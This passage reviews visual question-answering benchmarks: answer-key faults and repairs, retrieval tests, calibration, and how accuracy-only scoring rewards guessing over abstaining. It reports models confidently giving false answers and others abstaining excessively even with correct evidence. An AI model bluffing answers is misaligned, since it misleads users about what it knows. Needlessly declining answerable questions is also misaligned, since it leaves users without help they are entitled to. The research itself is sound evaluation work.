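The INFOSEEK figures add up to 49.6%, not 47%, presumably because some questions have more than one fault. Templates cause much of the ambiguity because they use the same wording for hundreds of entities. Turning a Wikidata fact into a question can also drop the detail that made the fact precise.

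Mensink and colleagues took a very different view, recording a single answer per question "since it is unambiguous given the knowledge base". A question can be ambiguous as worded and still have only one answer in its article. For example, "big" may mean tall or wide, but if the article gives only a height, a reader with the article will answer with the height. If 59% of the questions had rival answers in their articles, the experts' majority answer would be unlikely to have matched the key 86% of the time. The 59% is therefore better understood as the share of questions that are loosely worded than as the share that the benchmark marks unfairly.

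The ambiguity labels are also rough. Ma and colleagues classed 47% of INFOSEEK's questions as ambiguous but rewrote 76.1% of the INFOSEEK questions in their final test. They classed 59% of Encyclopedic-VQA's questions as ambiguous and rewrote 48.5% of those in the final test.

### How the repair worked

Ma and colleagues repaired both datasets in four steps:

1. Check the evidence. The two language models look for support for the listed answer in the article on the right entity. If both find none, the question goes. For Encyclopedic-VQA, they start from the section already marked as the source.
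2. Correct the answer. If the article gives a different value, DeepSeek-v3.2 replaces the listed answer with the article's. It may not supply a value from its own memory.
3. Clarify the question. The edit adds only the missing detail. A question about when a species mates becomes one about the season, because the listed answer is "spring" and the article also mentions late April and June.
4. Check the result. The new question must not give away its answer, and the article must support exactly one answer to it.

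Of the 71,335 INFOSEEK questions, 58,285 remained. Many repeated the same question about the same entity with another photograph, so the researchers kept one of each and took 1,924 for testing. They had changed 38.8% of the answers in this test set. On Encyclopedic-VQA, they kept all 4,750 questions and changed 2.9% of the answers.

Two annotators then used the correct evidence to answer a sample of the repaired questions. Their answers matched the key for 92.9% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 91.5% of the INFOSEEK ones. The annotators did not do the same for the original questions, so these figures measure the quality of the repaired sets but not how much the repairs improved them.

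Some of the remaining faults are hard to fix with a small edit. One question asks in which year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened, and the answer key gives 1916. The article gives only the construction dates, 1909 to 1916, and the building may not have opened in the year it was finished. A language model checking for "1916" could easily accept this answer, but the human annotators objected to it.

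Having people review every question is more reliable, but it can mean discarding most of them. *WikiVQABench* (Shbita, Li and Gentile, 2026) used a small language model to write 2,369 multiple-choice questions from Wikidata facts and image captions. Reviewers kept only 344, rejecting the other 85.5% because the facts were wrong, the picture did not fit the text or the question needed too little outside knowledge. INFOSEEK's templates, which people wrote, should produce fewer errors. Chen and colleagues inspected 500 of their generated examples and found at most 1.2% incorrect. But with over a million examples, INFOSEEK is too large for people to review every question.

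### What changed when the systems ran again

Ma and colleagues ran each system on the same questions before and after the repair, with the same photographs and articles. They also tested CoMeM, a system that compresses retrieved articles before the model reads them.

| System | INFOSEEK, original | INFOSEEK, repaired | Encyclopedic-VQA, original | Encyclopedic-VQA, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
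| Wiki-PRF | 44.9% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| IBA | 34.5% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| EchoSight | 30.9% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% |
| CoMeM | 24.3% | 23.5% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, no retrieval | 21.4% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, no retrieval | 5.8% | 6.6% | 12.9% | 12.7% |

When researchers rewrote almost half of the questions in Encyclopedic-VQA, no score changed by more than 1.2 points. This is the best evidence that the benchmark's loose wording does little harm.

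The order changed on INFOSEEK, where IBA gained 7.9 points and overtook ReflectiVA, while Wiki-PRF's lead over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2. With 1,924 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so IBA and Wiki-PRF are now effectively level. IBA's lead over ReflectiVA is more reliable. The results for dates are much less reliable because there were only 97 such questions, of which IBA answered 46 correctly (47.4%) and ReflectiVA 33 (34.0%).

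Ma and colleagues infer that choosing one good section of text, as IBA and EchoSight do, works better than the original scores suggested. That may partly explain the results, but it can't explain why Qwen2.5-VL gained 6.9 points without reading any text. Another possible explanation is that the answering models in Wiki-PRF and ReflectiVA had trained on INFOSEEK. They could have learned, for instance, that the answer to a question about where an animal lives is usually a country, so clearer questions would help them little. IBA, EchoSight and Qwen2.5-VL had no such training and benefited from the extra detail. LLaVA-1.5 does not fit this pattern well, since it gained less than a point.

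The marking rule also affects the order. *Ground Then Rank*, the paper that introduced IBA, already reported IBA ahead of ReflectiVA on the unrepaired questions, 37.8% to 36.4%, with text answers marked by BEM instead of exact matching. Three of IBA's four developers also worked on the audit, so an independent rerun would be useful.

To find out which repairs mattered, the researchers looked at 664 INFOSEEK questions for which EchoSight had chosen a section from the right article:

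| What they repaired | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 353 | 60.1% | 75.1% |
| Question and answer | 241 | 34.0% | 45.2% |
| Answer only | 70 | 44.2% | 44.3% |

Correcting the answer alone made almost no difference. Seventy questions are too few to be sure, but this would make sense if many corrections were as small as the one to the McLaren's mass. Wording the questions more clearly helped much more, partly because EchoSight then chose better sections. For example, adding "dry weight" to the McLaren question led EchoSight to choose the section on the car's design, which contained the figure.

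### Adding a second entity to the picture

Most photographs in both benchmarks have one main subject, so a system rarely has to work out what "this lake" refers to. People's own photographs often have several. Ma and colleagues tested how much the systems depend on having a single subject by placing a second picture beside the original and leaving the answer and the knowledge base unchanged.

In one version, the second picture showed the same kind of entity, and the researchers specified in the question which one they were asking about. For example, they put a picture of Lake Turgoyak to the left of one of Elk Lake and asked about the lake "on the right". In the other version, the second picture showed something different, such as a lizard, and the question stayed the same.

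A strange layout can also confuse an image search, even if it adds no new entity. The researchers therefore ran two controls, one with a blank panel beside the original and one with the original shown twice. The table gives recall at 1 for the initial search:

| Picture | INFOSEEK | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original alone | 43.1% | 12.8% |
| Original shown twice | 36.9% | 9.9% |
| Original and a blank panel | 26.2% | 6.3% |
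| Original and a different kind of entity | 20.4% | 2.9% |
| Original and the same kind of entity | 14.7% | 3.5% |

Recall on the full repaired INFOSEEK set was 43.5%, so the questions in this test were about as easy to search for as the rest. Adding a second entity cut recall by half or more, but part of that loss came from the layout. On INFOSEEK, recall fell by 28.4 points with a second entity of the same kind, 16.9 with a blank panel, and 6.2 with the original image shown twice. Layout accounts for between a fifth and three-fifths of the drop, depending on which control is the fairer comparison.

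Much of the rest is explained by how the systems search. The initial search compares whole pictures and ignores the question, so it cannot use the words "on the right". A system that first cropped the picture to the relevant half would probably do much better. Wiki-PRF called its tool for locating objects 383 times on the original INFOSEEK pictures, with one entity, but 266 and 212 times on the two altered versions, with two. Ma and colleagues suspect this is because its training rewarded correct answers and not successful searches.

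Answer accuracy fell along with search performance. On INFOSEEK, IBA fell from 40.1% to about 21% in both versions, and Wiki-PRF fell from 43.9% to 23.6% in the version with the same kind of entity and to 25.9% in the version with a different kind. Two annotators who had the right article could answer 86.0% and 89.5% of sampled questions, so most of the altered questions remained answerable.

The annotators also found two photographs in a sample of 100 that don't show the subject of the question. One INFOSEEK question asks which country "this building" is in, but the photograph shows a computer on display in the building, the Musée Bolo. Editing the text can't fix these mismatches. In this example, even a model that identified the computer would have to guess that the question was about the museum.

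### What the questions leave out

Both benchmarks are in English and use English Wikipedia, so they cannot measure how well a model answers in other languages or about entities that only other editions of Wikipedia cover. They also leave out entities with no article of their own, such as a village chapel whose history a visitor might ask about.

Encyclopedic-VQA covers only species and landmarks, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model can answer questions about paintings, cars or food. INFOSEEK is broader and includes food and vehicles, but Chen and colleagues name artworks and medical information as areas for future work.

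INFOSEEK's automatically generated answers come from a copy of Wikidata made on 3 October 2022, so a model that gives a newer figure may get no marks, as with Encyclopedic-VQA.

### How many wrong answers are errors of the key?

The reruns give a rough estimate of the share of errors caused by flaws in INFOSEEK. EchoSight got 69.1% of the original questions wrong, and the repair reduced that by 6.3 points, or about 9% of its errors. IBA's errors fell by 12%, while Wiki-PRF's did not fall.

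These shares leave out the questions that Ma and colleagues removed. If EchoSight failed on all of those, its score on the full set would be:

0.817 × 30.9 ≈ 25.2%

If all the questions and answers had been sound, it might have scored 37.2%, as it did on the repaired set. Faulty ones would then account for 12.0 of the 74.8 points it lost, or 16%. The same calculation gives 20% for IBA and 11% for Wiki-PRF.

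But EchoSight probably does not fail on all of the removed questions. *ReAG* lists EchoSight at 30.4% on the ordinary validation set with the same answering model, well above 25.2%. Either the system often guesses the unsupported answers correctly, or the 1,924 test questions are harder than the others that Ma and colleagues kept. A reasonable estimate is that faults in the questions or key cause about a tenth, and perhaps as many as a fifth, of the errors by systems like EchoSight and IBA. Even that may be slightly high, because a more specific question is also easier to guess.

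On Encyclopedic-VQA, repairing the answer key removed less than 2% of any system's errors. Some faults remained in the repaired key, since people still disagreed with about 7% of its answers.

Faults in the answer key matter more for systems that make fewer errors. On the 664 INFOSEEK questions where EchoSight had the right article, the repair reduced its wrong answers from about 339 to 259, or by 24%. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the key or the marking could also explain many of the errors PaLM made when it had the correct section.

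Questions that every model misses are therefore a good place to look for faults. *DatBench* (2026) used a VLM to judge the questions that all the tested models had failed in other visual benchmarks. On ChartQAPro, a set of questions about charts, the VLM rejected 335 of 693 as ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. On OCR-VQA, which tests reading text in images, it rejected 5,531 of 6,068.

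## Do the scores tell a hallucination from an honest "I don't know"?

The scores do not separate the two, because INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA give credit only for correct answers. A model that replies "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that invents a date. A model that scores 20% may have answered the other 80% of questions falsely, declined to answer them, or done some of each. Correcting the answer key would not help, because both kinds of reply would still score zero.

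### Why guessing never costs anything

Suppose a model is shown a photo of Point Reyes Lighthouse and assigns a 10% probability to the answer 1975. If it abstains, it scores 0. If it answers 1975, it scores 1 point when correct, or 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of marking, however small the chance of being right. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

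Like most tests of language models, INFOSEEK and Encyclopedic-VQA give no credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found the same in nine of the ten widely used tests they examined. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the same case.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost k points:

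expected score = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering pays only if the expected score is above 0, which means:

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 10% sure of 1975 would lose 0.8 points on average by answering with k = 1, and 2.6 points with k = 3. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule but start from the threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.

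A penalty can also reverse the ranking of two models. If two models each know the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, one might abstain on the remaining 800 while the other guesses and gets 80 of them right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Points with k = 1 | Points with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 200 | 0 | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Always guesses | 280 | 720 | 28% | −440 | −1,880 |

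Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt, as some school exams do, because a model otherwise lacks that information. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on text questions with instructions of this kind. In one version, a wrong answer lost 100 points, so answering improved the expected score only when the model's chance of being right was above 99%.

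Nobody can apply such a penalty to published INFOSEEK or Encyclopedic-VQA scores, because accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers were false.

Questions about obscure entities are especially likely to produce bluffs. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can't infer facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. The year a lighthouse was automated is nearly as arbitrary. But Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

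### Counting abstentions separately

In April 2026, Moratelli and colleagues released VLM-DeflectionBench, which records abstentions and false answers separately. It has 2,775 questions, of which 1,646 come from INFOSEEK and 185 from Encyclopedic-VQA. Most of the rest come from WebQA, a set of questions modelled on web searches.

Each question comes with correct evidence and several distractors, which are texts or pictures that seem relevant but don't contain the answer. For the INFOSEEK questions, the researchers found distractors by searching Wikipedia for pages that matched the photograph. They removed any distractor that let one of four test models answer correctly.

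The models receive the questions under four conditions: no evidence, only the correct evidence, the correct evidence plus two distractors, and only distractors. A reliable model should answer when it has the correct evidence and nearly always abstain when it has only distractors. The standard prompt instructs the models to answer only if confident and otherwise to abstain.

GPT-4o then labels each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A person who labelled 400 of the replies agreed with GPT-4o on 92.6% of them. The researchers report testing 20 VLMs, although their main table lists 19. These are the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with points per 100 questions calculated using the penalty rule above:

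| Evidence | Model | Correct | Abstained | False | Points, k = 1 | Points, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 | 23.7% | 1.5% | 74.8% | −51.1 | −200.7 |
| None | Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 65.0% | 28.3% | −21.6 | −78.2 |
| Correct | GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 60.5 | 35.3 |
| Correct | Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 9.2% | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Mixed | GPT-5 | 59.5% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 34.0 | −17.0 |
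| Mixed | Claude Opus 4 | 32.1% | 59.4% | 8.5% | 23.6 | 6.6 |
| Misleading | GPT-5 | 4.1% | 61.2% | 34.7% | −30.6 | −100.0 |
| Misleading | Claude Opus 4 | 0.7% | 88.3% | 11.1% | −10.4 | −32.6 |

Given no evidence, GPT-5 scores much higher than Claude Opus 4 on accuracy but much lower under either penalty. With those penalties, a model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both. Claude Opus 4 gave fewer false answers because it answered fewer questions. It showed no sign of being better at picking the ones it knew, since it was right on 19% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for GPT-5.

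With the correct evidence, GPT-5 is ahead by every measure, because Claude Opus 4 still declined to answer 41.7% of questions. With mixed evidence, GPT-5 leads when the penalty for a false answer is 1, but Claude Opus 4 leads when it is 3.

Some open models rarely abstained. Given only misleading evidence, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered falsely 83.9% of the time and abstained 13.7%. Adding distractors lowered accuracy without making models much more likely to abstain. As the number of distractors rose from one to ten, the accuracy of Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, fell from 37.5% to 18.3%, while its abstention rate rose only from 52.0% to 55.9%. This is a concern for retrieval systems that pass a dozen or more sections to the model, most of them about the wrong entity.

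Moratelli and colleagues also report four models' results separately for each benchmark. When given the correct evidence, the models answered 65% to 80% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions correctly, but 37% to 57% of the INFOSEEK ones. With the same evidence, Claude Opus 4 abstained on 26.5% of the Encyclopedic-VQA questions and 53.0% of the INFOSEEK ones. Some of the INFOSEEK abstentions may have been justified, because the articles don't support many of that benchmark's answers.

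### What a stricter prompt costs

If models guess too much, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Moratelli and colleagues tested this with four levels of instruction, from no mention of abstaining to a demand that the model refuse if it has any doubt. Mistral-Small-3.1 responded strongly:

| Instruction to abstain | Mixed evidence: correct | Mixed evidence: abstained | Mixed evidence: false | Misleading evidence: abstained |
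|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 57.6% |
| Soft | 51.0% | 27.3% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Moderate | 23.5% | 61.6% | 14.9% | 83.8% |
| Severe | 9.2% | 89.9% | 0.9% | 98.2% |

The severe prompt almost eliminated false answers, but with mixed evidence it also cost Mistral most of its correct ones. Compared with no instruction, it removed 24.5 points of false answers and 48.5 points of correct answers. The exchange is worthwhile only if a false answer costs about twice as much as a correct one earns:

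48.5 / 24.5 ≈ 2.0

A user checking a medicine might accept that, but a tourist asking about a church probably wouldn't.

Claude Opus 4 was less sensitive to the wording when it had mixed evidence. Its accuracy fell from 37.7% with no abstention instruction to 32.0% with the severe one, and its false answers fell from 10.3% to 5.7%. But without any evidence, it abstained on 32.7% of questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, 65.0% with the moderate prompt and 97.8% with the severe one.

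The 65.0% is therefore partly a result of the prompt. GPT-5 was not one of the four models tested, so other instructions could widen or narrow the gap between the two models.

### How far the abstention rates can be trusted

Moratelli and colleagues kept a question in VLM-DeflectionBench only if four open models (Gemma3-27B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B and VL-Rethinker-72B) all answered it wrongly without evidence. This filter raises the rate of false answers, so the benchmark's rates do not describe INFOSEEK or Encyclopedic-VQA as a whole.

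The rule also required a wrong answer from each model, so a single abstention removed a question. This favours questions that models tend to answer rather than decline. When tested without evidence, the four models gave false answers to 88% to 94% of the questions, largely because of how the questions were selected. Other models of similar size gave fewer false answers (73.8% for Ovis2-34B, for example).

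Only 5.6% of the INFOSEEK questions and 4.9% of the Encyclopedic-VQA ones survived. It would be a mistake to conclude that only about 5% of the questions need retrieval and that models can answer the rest from memory. That would be hard to reconcile with the roughly 20% that small models score without retrieval. Some questions dropped out because one model guessed correctly. If each of the four had an independent 10% chance of guessing right, at least one would succeed on about a third of the questions:

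1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Others dropped out because a model abstained, none of the four models could answer even with the correct evidence, or fewer than five usable distractors remained.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 23.7% and 27.0% of the remaining questions correctly without evidence. Moratelli and colleagues suspect that the benchmark data had leaked into the models' training. Alternatively, these models may know more than the four open ones used for the filter.

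The instructions make it harder to interpret the results when models receive no evidence. Moratelli and colleagues say they told models to rely only on the evidence supplied, but the wording they print is looser. It describes a retrieval setting and asks the model to abstain if it is unsure or has insufficient information. Under either version, a model that abstains when it receives no evidence may be following instructions rather than recognising a gap in its knowledge. A model that correctly recalls a date may lack confidence in it or may be ignoring the request to use the evidence.

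It isn't always clear when abstaining is wrong, either. One example from Encyclopedic-VQA shows a photograph of a snake and asks what this reptile eats. The correct evidence describes the diet of "M. tener", a coral snake, but Mistral-Small-3.1 declined to answer because the text didn't establish which species was in the picture. Ovis2-16B and Claude Opus 4 treated the text as describing the snake in the picture and answered correctly. The researchers class Mistral's reply as excessive caution, but declining would have been right if the search had returned text about the wrong species.

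The paper's overall accuracy figures for mixed evidence are also about ten points lower than the averages of its results by source, which are 41.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 33.6% for Mistral-Small-3.1. Using the higher figure for Claude Opus 4 would not change which model leads at either penalty.

### Are models as sure as they should be?

To follow a rule such as "answer only if you are more than 75% confident", a model must be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A model that answers only 20% of questions correctly is still calibrated if it reports 20% confidence in each answer.

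The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives dates for ten lighthouses. It says that it is 90% sure of five of them, and three of those are right. It says that it is 50% sure of the other five, and two of those are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and 10 points, and the error is their average, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

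0.5 × |60 − 90| + 0.5 × |40 − 50| = 20 points

Mensink and colleagues did not measure models' confidence, but two later benchmarks did, using similar questions.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVQA*, tested 18 VLMs on 2,025 questions in Chinese and English. Some ask for a fact about an entity, such as the year in which the person in a picture was born, while others test skills such as reading text or counting. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *WorldVQA*, asked models only to name what a picture shows, with 3,500 questions ranging from famous logos to rare species. Both papers count abstentions separately:

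| Benchmark | Model | Correct | Abstained | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleVQA | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.8% | 6.0% | 41.2% |
| SimpleVQA | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 7.8% | 45.0% |
| SimpleVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.2% | 5.1% | 51.7% |
| SimpleVQA | Doubao-vision-pro-128k | 39.7% | 20.8% | 39.5% |
| WorldVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% |
| WorldVQA | Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% |
| WorldVQA | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% |
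| WorldVQA | GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% |
| WorldVQA | GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% |

On WorldVQA, GPT-5.2 gives 3.5 points more correct answers than GPT-5.1, but also 7.4 points more wrong ones. Even a penalty of half a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5.1 ahead. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show GPT-5.2 as an improvement, without the increase in wrong answers.

More recent SimpleVQA results often can't show whether models now give fewer false answers or simply abstain less, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), for example, reports accuracies of about 55% to 58% in its base settings, slightly above that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

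WorldVQA marks some answers wrong that aren't hallucinations. It rejects answers that are too general, such as "dog" for a Bichon Frise, and Zhou and colleagues report that models often use words like "flower" for plants they can't identify. As with "architect" for Thomas Telford, such an answer is marked wrong but doesn't mislead anyone.

Zhou and colleagues left questions about people out of the overall scores because the closed models often refuse to identify anyone for privacy reasons. Such abstentions also need careful interpretation, because a model that refuses to name someone may still be able to identify them.

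Zhou and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. All the models were badly overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence score of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases, although fewer than half of its answers on the benchmark were correct. A user who accepted only answers with scores of at least 95% would therefore discard fewer than 15% of them.

Even the best-calibrated model, Kimi K2.5, had a calibration error of 37.9%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence must have been about 84%, compared with an accuracy of about 46%. GPT-5.1 was the only model that clearly used low confidence scores, though its overall calibration error was slightly higher than Kimi's. Cheng and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy on SimpleVQA and concluded that models were overconfident there too.

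Part of this overconfidence probably comes from how the researchers selected the questions. Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their test models answered correctly, and removed some other easy ones. Cheng and colleagues discarded questions that four models all got right. Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its confidence in the remaining ones, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widens. The models would look better calibrated on an ordinary mix of questions, though neither paper gives the figures needed to calculate how much better.

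Asking for a best guess also keeps a model from abstaining, so its stated confidence doesn't show what it would do if it could decline. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by raising a confidence threshold in the prompt and checking whether the model answers fewer questions and gets fewer wrong.

Accuracy and caution are still separate qualities in models from late 2026, at least on text questions. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores them separately. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models released in November, the 375B-A23B model scored far better than three closed models at avoiding hallucination but worse than all three on accuracy. The test's overall score can fall below zero, and The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports that only four of 40 models had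 a positive score when Gemini 3 Pro led.

### Do models register that they cannot answer?

A model that gives a false answer with 95% confidence might have no information that it doesn't know the answer, or it might have that information and not use it. Several studies from 2026 looked for this information in models' internal activity.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested models on 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs. Half were unanswerable because the photograph lacked the necessary visual evidence. Given only the photograph and the question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models on 16.3%.

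When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly rejected 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. Some of that difference arose because the closed models rejected more questions in general, including almost a third of the answerable ones.

He and Chen then looked for a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal activity, just before it began to reply, that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. In a late layer, scores along this direction ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The activity therefore contained useful information about whether the model could answer, even though the model usually answered anyway. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about physics questions on videos.

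He and Chen also trained models to write down whether to answer or abstain before replying. On their own test set, this training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share of correct decisions from 59.3% to 88.7%. The skill transferred poorly to UNK-VQA, another set of unanswerable questions, where the smaller 3B version improved only from 50.6% to 55.4%.

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to change the behaviour of LLaVA-1.6 without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. They then strengthened features that were more active when the model abstained and weakened features that were more active when it answered.

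| UNK-VQA test | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Prompt encouraging abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Adjusted features | 31.5% | 50.3% |

The prompt had much the same effect as the severe prompt had on Mistral, while adjusting the features gave a better but still modest balance. The method worked best when the question didn't fit the picture or the answer options didn't fit the question, and less well when the question made sense but the correct option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal represents "I cannot answer this".

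Spatial questions are difficult too. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested whether models abstain when an object is hidden or the viewing angle is misleading. It measured precision, the share of a model's abstentions that occurred in these cases, and recall, the share of these cases in which the model abstained. No model exceeded 55% on both measures.

All these studies of VLMs test pictures or answer options that are incomplete or misleading. With a clear photograph of Point Reyes and an answerable question about its automation, the model instead has to detect a gap in its own memory, which may be harder. SimpleVQA offers a hint of this. When Cheng and colleagues withheld the pictures, GPT-4o abstained on 63.2% of the questions. With the pictures, it abstained on only 7.8%, although it got almost half of the questions wrong.

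The closest evidence on entities comes from probes by Vo and colleagues, which suggest that models contain some information about gaps in their recognition and knowledge. The researchers did not use the probes to make models abstain.

Training can also reward abstention directly. In experiments with text models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. Such a reward can set the same threshold for answering as a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is the same if a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention earns 0.
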